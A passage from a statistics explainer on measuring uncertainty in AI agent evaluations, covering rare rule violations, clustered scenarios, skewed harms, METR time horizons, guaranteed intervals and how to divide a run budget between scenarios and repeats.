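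Resampling whole clusters doesn't help if none contains a violation. Suppose an agent always breaks the rule in 5% of scenarios and never does in the others. A sample of twelve scenarios has a 54% chance of including none where the agent breaks the rule, and running each scenario a thousand times wouldn't change that. The Bakirov–Székely theorem doesn't help either, because the cluster estimates are far from normal.

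Kylie Anglin's *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* studies rarity and clustering together in estimates of text classifiers' accuracy, where errors are the rare event. At a true accuracy of 95%, the textbook and percentile bootstrap intervals both had 66% coverage with 20 independent texts and about 40% with ten. Nearly all of the misses occur because both intervals collapse to a single point at 100% when the sample contains no errors. The chance of such a sample is 36% with 20 texts and 60% with ten.

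Anglin addresses this by adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data before bootstrapping. These pseudo-counts let resamples differ even when the real scores are identical, and their effect shrinks as the sample grows. For clustered data, the method adds an invented cluster containing one success and one failure. For independent data, adding two successes and two failures overcorrected when accuracy was high and the sample was small.

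Anglin tested the methods on a simulated population of 2,000 people who had each written 60 texts. The classifier's accuracy averaged 90% and varied between people, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. With about 30 texts per person, an interval that ignored clustering had only about 65% coverage. The results for samples of 20 people were:

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts, resampling people | 91.7% |
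| Pseudo-counts, resampling people and then their texts | 94.7% |
| Formula with adjusted sample size, no t correction | 93.0% |
| Formula with adjusted sample size and t correction | 94.7% |

Resampling people and then texts within each person counts the chance variation between texts twice, because each person's average already contains it. This extra variation probably offsets the bootstrap's tendency to underestimate uncertainty when there are few clusters. With about three texts per person, two-stage resampling made the intervals wider than necessary, and Anglin recommends resampling only people.

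The adjusted formula is easier to apply. It divides the number of scores by the design effect, multiplies by (1.96/t)² and uses the result as n in a formula such as Wilson's. In the invented data, the t correction reduces the effective sample from 22 runs to 17.5. The Wilson interval is then 0.14 to 0.53, compared with 0.08 to 0.52 from batch means with one batch per scenario.

With no violations, the evaluator can't estimate a design effect, because the scores don't vary. The evaluator can instead be conservative and count scenarios rather than runs. If none of twelve scenarios produces a violation in five runs, the exact interval for the share of scenarios that would produce at least one violation in five runs reaches 26%. The average violation rate can't be higher than that share, so 26% is an upper limit for the rate too. Treating all 60 runs as independent would give 6%, but only outside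 evidence that scenarios differ little could justify that figure.

### Skewness and one-sided limits

Many safety decisions depend on only one end of an interval. For example, a developer might release an agent if the upper confidence limit for expected harm is below a threshold. An unusually reliable lower limit doesn't help with that decision. Skewness matters here because it affects the two ends in opposite directions.

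Let γ be the skewness of the scores, which is positive if a few scores are much larger than the rest. For continuous scores, the chances that one-sided 95% limits miss the true average are approximately

- upper limit too low: 5% + 11% × γ/√n
- lower limit too high: 5% − 11% × γ/√n

These errors shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, but in a two-sided interval they cancel, leaving errors that shrink in proportion to 1/n. A two-sided interval can therefore have good overall coverage even when nearly all its misses are on the dangerous side.

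For example, with 100 scores from an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, the upper limit of a two-sided 90% interval is too low about 7.2% of the time and the lower limit is too high about 2.8% of the time. The total miss rate is the intended 10%, but the misses are split unevenly. Quadrupling the number of scores only halves the imbalance.

The upper limit is too low because samples with few large harms have both a low average and a low estimated spread. The interval is therefore short when its centre is too low. The t critical value doesn't correct this because it is derived for normal data, where the average and the estimated spread vary independently.

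Binary scores are very skewed when violations are rare. At a violation rate of 1%, the skewness γ is 9.8, and reducing the error from skewness to one percentage point takes roughly 12,000 runs. The number of violations must be whole, which adds a rounding error. This error also shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and it doesn't cancel between the two ends of the interval. Because of the rounding error, the textbook interval's coverage can drop suddenly when an evaluator adds a few runs.

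Rare but very large harms make these intervals even less reliable. Suppose an agent usually causes about $10 of damage per run but causes $100,000 of damage once in 500 runs. The true average is about $210. In 82% of studies with 100 runs, no large loss occurs. In those studies, the one-sided upper confidence limit is about $12 if the small losses have a standard deviation of $10. The true average is more than 17 times that limit, and the error can't be detected from the data. Batching or resampling the same 100 losses can't fix it, because none of them is large.

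Scores with partial credit or degrees of severity can have similar problems. Arawjo simulated continuous scores between 0 and 1, including distributions where 70% of scores were zero. The ordinary t interval averaged 91.4% coverage but fell to 37.6% in the worst case. Arawjo recommends calculating the t interval for the logit of the average score m, log(m/(1 − m)), and converting the endpoints back to the original scale. This keeps the interval between 0 and 1 and allows it to extend further on one side. The logit interval averaged 95.1% coverage, with a worst case of 90.4%, but it still depends on the sample containing some large scores.

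### METR's time horizons

Skewness also affects statistics that come from a fitted curve. METR, like AISI, estimates time horizons. It does so at success rates of 50% and 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a logistic curve relating success to task length, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate.

METR (2026) describes its uncertainty calculation in a note on modelling assumptions. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task a weight of 1/√(family size) to limit the influence of large families. It then draws families with replacement, tasks within those families, and attempts at each task. For each resample, it recalculates the weights and refits the curve, and it builds the interval from the variation in the results. Like AISI's calculation, this is case A because it uses only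 stored scores.

When METR first reported a 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it estimated about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The cheap bootstrap would suit this statistic poorly because its intervals are always symmetric, and a symmetric interval that reached 98 hours would have to start at about −69 hours. Applying it to the logarithm of the time horizon would help but would not fully reproduce the asymmetry, because the upper end is nearly seven times the estimate, while the estimate is only about 2.4 times the lower end.

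The upper end is so uncertain because METR has few long tasks. To find the task length at which success falls below 50%, METR needs tasks long enough for the agent to fail often. If a resample omits most of the failures, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length. METR now says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so it would partly cancel when comparing two models. METR resamples independently for each model, so readers can't tell from its published intervals how much would cancel.

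Measuring higher reliability requires far more data. In a note on time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. This matches the exact calculation, in which 300 successes without a failure give a one-sided upper limit of 1% for the failure rate. The tasks would also need a labelling error rate far below 1%. If broken tasks limited every model to a 98% success rate, all models would appear to have a 99% time horizon of zero.

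### Guaranteed intervals for bounded scores

The exact binomial interval works only for scores of 0 or 1. Some other intervals guarantee coverage at every sample size for independent scores between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of their distribution, but the evaluator must know the largest and smallest possible scores.

One such interval measures how far the observed average m is from each candidate average q:

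d(m, q) = m × ln(m/q) + (1 − m) × ln((1 − m)/(1 − q))

The 95% interval contains every q for which n × d(m, q) is at most ln(2/0.05), or 3.69. Here n is the number of scores, m is their average, and d(m, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between binary distributions with averages m and q. The interval is valid for all scores between 0 and 1 because, among scores in that range with a given average, binary scores vary the most.

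With no violations in 100 runs, this interval reaches 3.6%, as does the exact binomial interval. At an observed rate of one half, it gives 0.50 ± 0.13 for 100 scores, compared with ± 0.10 for the t interval. In large samples, its half-length for binary scores is 2.72 standard errors instead of 1.96, or 39% longer.

The guarantee widens the interval more when the scores vary little. If 100 scores have an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the t interval runs from 0.28 to 0.32, but the guaranteed interval runs from 0.19 to 0.43. Better versions take the observed spread into account by comparing the data with every possible distribution between 0 and 1, not just binary ones.

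Deep, Bassamboo and Juneja (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimality Theory of Confidence Intervals of the Mean*, prove that such intervals are the shortest possible as the permitted error δ shrinks towards zero. They require intervals to have correct coverage at every sample size and ends that settle at fixed values in this limit. He and Lam instead fix the confidence level and let the data grow.

Their result depends on how fast the number of runs grows compared with ln(1/δ). If the number of runs grows more slowly, any valid interval stays as wide as the whole range of possible averages. If it grows at the same rate, the interval approaches a fixed length that no valid method satisfying their conditions can beat. If it grows faster, the interval can shrink to a point. Evaluators can therefore reach higher confidence with relatively few extra runs. Showing that a violation rate is below 1% takes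 299 runs without a violation at 95% confidence and 688 at 99.9%.

For binary scores in large samples, the guaranteed interval is 39% longer than the normal interval at 95% confidence and 18% longer at 99.9%. The difference disappears only as δ approaches zero, so the optimality result doesn't mean that the guaranteed interval is shortest at 95%.

Deep and colleagues also consider runs whose costs vary randomly, as those of agent attempts often do. In their limit, the best achievable interval length for a fixed budget depends only on the average cost per run, so occasional very expensive attempts affect it only by raising that average.

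In the example of rare $100,000 losses, suppose the developer knows that no run can lose more than that. After 100 runs with only small losses, the guaranteed one-sided upper limit is about $3,000. This is 14 times the true average of $210, but the $12 limit from the t interval was far too low. If the observed average equalled the true one, it would take roughly 4,600 runs to bring the guaranteed limit down to twice the true average.

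Guaranteed intervals are usually too wide for case B, where there are only a few results. If six models fine-tuned on separate batches have an average success rate of 0.30, the interval based on d(m, q) runs from 0.02 to 0.81. Intervals built this way cover the average success rate of models trained on batches of that size at least 95% of the time, even if the six results are skewed, but one this wide would settle almost no release decisions.

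## Dividing the budget between more tasks and more repeats

An evaluator with a budget of 60 runs can often choose how many scenarios to test and how many times to run each one. This choice can change the confidence interval's length far more than the choice among batch means, the batched jackknife and the cheap bootstrap, which give the same average length in large samples.

### Four ways to spend 60 runs

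Suppose an evaluator tests M scenarios and runs each one R times. As before, σ_b² is the variance of the true violation rates between scenarios, and σ_w² is the average variance of scores within a scenario. The earlier formula for the variance of an average of clustered scores can then be written as

σ_b²/M + σ_w²/(MR)

The first term depends only on the number of tasks and the second only on the total number of runs. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive this formula by treating the tasks as independent draws from a wider population. They warn that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

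In the invented data, σ_b² is about 0.095 and σ_w² about 0.125. With these values, 60 runs give the following results, where the half-lengths come from batch means with one scenario per batch:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error | Expected half-length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.061 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.072 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.134 | 0.33 |

The interval from six scenarios is 2.7 times as long as the one from 60. Most of the difference comes from the standard error and the rest from the larger t critical value. If new scenarios cost nothing, running each one once is always best, because extra scenarios shrink the first term and leave the second unchanged.

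Miller gives an example where the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes σ_w² twice as large as σ_b². Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. With the same total number of answers, asking twice as many questions once each would cut the variance by half, and asking four times as many would cut it by three quarters.

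### When a new scenario costs more than a run

Someone has to write each scenario, build its environment and check that the scoring works. Suppose this costs as much as *a* runs. A budget worth B runs then pays for B/(a + R) scenarios, and the variance becomes

(a + R)(σ_b² + σ_w²/R)/B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on R. One, Rσ_b², grows with the number of repeats, and the other, aσ_w²/R, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

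R = √(a × σ_w²/σ_b²)

If a new scenario costs as much as ten runs, the best number of repeats for the invented data is √(10 × 0.125/0.095), or about 3.6. The next table shows what a budget worth 180 runs would buy:

| Runs of each scenario | Scenarios | Standard error | Expected half-length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.117 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.102 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.100 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.109 | 0.24 |
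| 20 | 6 | 0.130 | 0.32 |

The best number of repeats falls from about six to two as the intraclass correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the plausible range. Any number from two to five is almost equally good, so a rough guess at the variances is enough.

Because of the square root, the best number of repeats grows slowly as scenarios become more expensive. It would be only about 36 even if a scenario cost as much as 1,000 runs.

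*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends estimating the variances in a small pilot study. It treats prompt wording as a third source of variation, alongside items and repeats, and uses the pilot's results to project the standard error of other designs. If the pilot produces no violations, the formula gives no value for R. Adding scenarios is then safer than adding repeats, because a cautious exact interval uses the number of scenarios as its sample size, rather than the number of runs.

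### Performance on these tasks or on tasks of this kind

For the violation rate on the twelve scenarios themselves, the between-scenario term vanishes and the standard error is √(σ_w²/(MR)). Repeats keep reducing it, but for scenarios of this kind in general they soon stop helping:

| Runs of each of the twelve scenarios | Standard error for these scenarios | Standard error for scenarios of this kind |
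|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.102 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.023 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.089 |

Increasing the number of runs per scenario from five to 20 takes 180 more runs, or $18,000 at $100 per run. That halves the standard error for these scenarios but reduces the standard error for scenarios in general by only 8%. Using the same 180 runs for 36 new scenarios, at five runs each, would halve both standard errors, bringing the one for scenarios in general to 0.050, though the evaluator would also have to pay for writing the new scenarios.

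*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of interval for the same results. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an optical chip that separates light by wavelength, and scores each design between 0 and 1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted every task three times and averaged 0.316. The 95% interval was 0.305 to 0.326 with the task set held fixed. When the tasks were resampled as well, the interval was 0.230 to 0.400, about eight times as wide.

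Resampling only three runs per task understates the variance within tasks by a third, so the shorter interval should be about 22% longer. This correction hardly affects the comparison.

Differences between tasks account for about 93% of the variance here, so running each task three times instead of once reduces the standard error for tasks of this kind by only about 2%. According to the formula for R, running each task a second time is a better use of the budget than adding new tasks only if a new task costs more than about 27 runs. It may well cost that much, because experts have to write a specification and build a simulation that grades the designs. For GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive agent in the benchmark, 27 runs would cost about $1,000, at about $37 each in model usage. Momeni and colleagues could not afford to repeat every task for every agent, and most agents attempted each task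 only once.

### How much agents vary from run to run

Coding agents are less consistent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperature settings (which control how randomly a model picks each token). Each of the twelve combinations ran the whole benchmark ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an apparent improvement of two or three points from a single pass could be luck.

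Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not make the scores more stable. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining variation partly to rounding and to how servers process requests in groups. In one case, two attempts at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

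Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behavior and can turn variation within questions into variation between them. In his example with evenly spread success rates, temperature zero makes the model always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can't reduce it.

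At the typical noise level that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes about nine passes through the benchmark, or 4,500 attempts, per agent. A one-point difference takes 36 passes. These figures apply to the benchmark's 500 tasks, and repeats help less when estimating performance on similar tasks in general. For example, one of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.5. Ten passes instead of one would reduce the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.5 for these 500 tasks, but only from 2.1 points to 1.6 for similar tasks in general, even if the tasks were independent of one another.

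More repeats also help when an evaluator is comparing ways of setting up an agent on the same few tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations of a coding agent five times on each of four scientific tasks. The configurations differed in the underlying model, time limit, instructions and other settings. In 42% of cases, the agent finished the task on some runs but not others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt at the task, 46% of the variance in scores came from differences between configurations and 54% from differences between repeats of the same configuration.

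With an average of five runs, the share of variance that reflects real differences between configurations rises from 46% to

5 × 0.46/(1 + 4 × 0.46) = 81%

Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that about five repeats are enough, on average, to tell configurations apart. The interval for any one configuration is still wide.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, σ_b² becomes the variance across tasks of the difference between their success rates, and it is often small. The noise within tasks comes from both models and doesn't cancel. Wang found that this noise is usually larger than σ_b², which makes repeats much more valuable for a comparison than for a single model's score.

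In Wang's example, accuracy is 50% on the 164 questions of the programming test HumanEval. A difference between two models must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the analysis uses one answer per question and ignores that both models answered the same questions. Either matching the models question by question or averaging many answers to each question lowers this threshold to eight points, and doing both lowers it to between two and four.

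Repeats helped even more when Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from noise within tasks, so averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total standard error by about three quarters. The variance within tasks was about 36 times the variance from the choice of tasks, so if a new task cost as much as ten pairs of runs, the best number of repeats would be √(10 × 36), or about 19, compared with 3.6 for the invented data. Developers should therefore usually run more repeats when testing whether a new version breaks rules less often than the old one than when measuring the violation rate itself.

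The number of tasks such a comparison needs depends on the benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, checked how often a random subset of a benchmark's tasks leads to the same decision between two agents as the full benchmark. On AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough, but SWE-bench Verified required 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, 27% of comparisons were still undecided with 95% of the tasks.

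### Giving noisy tasks more repeats

An evaluator who cares only about a fixed set of tasks doesn't have to run them equally often. A scenario that produces a violation half the time is much noisier than one that almost never does. If task i gets nᵢ runs and its scores have standard deviation σᵢ, the variance of the average is

(1/M²) × Σσᵢ²/nᵢ

For a fixed total number of runs, this is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to σᵢ (Neyman allocation). The evaluator doesn't know σᵢ in advance, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs every task a few times as a pilot and uses the results to allocate the remaining runs.

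The simplest version of this would be dangerous in a safety evaluation because it would stop testing any scenario that produced no violations in the pilot. A scenario with a 10% violation rate has a 59% chance of producing none in five runs. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every task at least one further run and by using a Bayesian model that combines each task's results with those of the other tasks, so that the estimated noise is never zero.

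They also fix the weight of the pilot results in advance. Pooling all the runs of each task would bias the estimate, because a task that happened to produce no violations in the pilot would get few later runs to offset that chance result.

In tests on 107 combinations of models and benchmarks, using 1,024 stored answers per question, the method reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% with eight runs per task and 33.6% with 64, compared with equal repeats. An evaluator who knew every σᵢ could have reduced it by about 60%. The method helps little when the estimate is meant to apply to scenarios in general. In the invented data, cutting the noise within scenarios by a third would lower the standard error only from 0.100 to 0.096.

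### What disagreements between repeats reveal

One run per task is enough for a confidence interval for performance on tasks in general, because the spread of the scores then includes variation both between tasks and between repeated runs. For a fixed set of tasks, one run of each gives a good estimate but doesn't show how precise it is. Cheng and colleagues address this problem in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*.

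The starting point is a fixed grid of planned runs, such as 880 tasks with five runs each. The evaluator specifies the model version, settings and random seeds in advance, so each of the 4,400 planned runs has a definite outcome, success or failure, even if it is never carried out. The target is the share of successes in the whole grid. The evaluator selects runs at random and carries out only those. A 95% interval must contain the target for at least 95% of the possible selections, whatever the outcomes in the grid.

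Suppose the evaluator does one random run of each task and 40% succeed. If each task has the same outcome in all five planned runs, 40% is exactly the right answer. If every task instead has two successes and three failures, the right answer is also 40%, but the observed score could easily have been 38% or 42% by chance. With one run per task, the evaluator can't tell these cases apart, so an interval long enough for the second must also be long in the first. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for any valid 95% method of this kind, there is a grid in which all repeats agree and the interval's average end-to-end length is still at least about 0.29/√M when M is large.

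The remedy is to run some randomly chosen tasks twice. With 1,100 runs, the evaluator can run all 880 tasks once and 220 of them a second time. If few of these 220 pairs disagree, few tasks in the grid can have mixed outcomes, so the remaining planned runs can't change the score much. The simpler of the paper's two main formulas gives these 95% intervals:

| Pairs that disagree, out of 220 | Half-length |
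|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points |
| 22 | 2.7 points |

If the evaluator instead drew 1,100 runs at random from the whole grid, the half-length would be about 2.6 points for a score near 50%. With this formula, repeating tasks therefore gives a shorter interval only if fewer than about a tenth of the pairs disagree.

Cheng and colleagues also prove how fast the interval can shrink when all repeats agree. With M tasks and t second runs, the best achievable average length in the worst case is proportional to

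1/√(M(t + 1))

If the evaluator runs each task only once, making the interval ten times shorter takes 100 times as many tasks. If the evaluator repeats a fixed share of the tasks, it takes only ten times as many. If the evaluator can also skip about √M tasks and use the saved runs for repeats, the interval's width scales as 1/√(M(t + √M)), which is an improvement when t is small. No valid method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor, even if it uses earlier results to choose later runs.

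They tested the method on stored results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, for 16 model configurations. With 1,100 outputs per configuration, a more refined version of the interval was shorter on average than the interval from random sampling in 15 of the 16. The median reduction was 30.6%. Coverage was above 99%, so the intervals were still longer than necessary.

The results also show that an estimate can be accurate even when its confidence interval is long. With one run per task and no repeats, the estimate's mean squared error was already 89% lower than with random sampling, but the interval was 56% longer. The 220 repeats hardly affected the estimate's accuracy, and their benefit was almost entirely a shorter interval. Skipping tasks has a better theoretical rate, but in practice it gave intervals about 30% longer than random sampling.

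The method works only for binary outcomes and estimates only the result of the planned runs. To cover new runs of the same tasks, the evaluator has to widen the interval. With 4,400 planned runs, this moves each end out by about two percentage points and increases the chance of missing the target by up to five percentage points. The wider interval still doesn't cover new tasks. The method also requires many tasks. With twelve scenarios, two runs of each and no disagreements, the simpler formula gives a half-length of 27 percentage points.

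It has done poorly on agents so far. Cheng and colleagues replayed the SWE-bench attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues had collected, grouping them into planned runs of up to two attempts. Their interval was shorter than the one from random sampling in only 6 of 144 conditions. One likely reason is that an agent's outcomes on the same task vary too much between attempts. Over five runs, the median LiveCodeBench configuration had mixed outcomes on 11% of tasks, while the agent that solved 34.4% of SWE-bench tasks on average would have had mixed outcomes on about 37% of all tasks.
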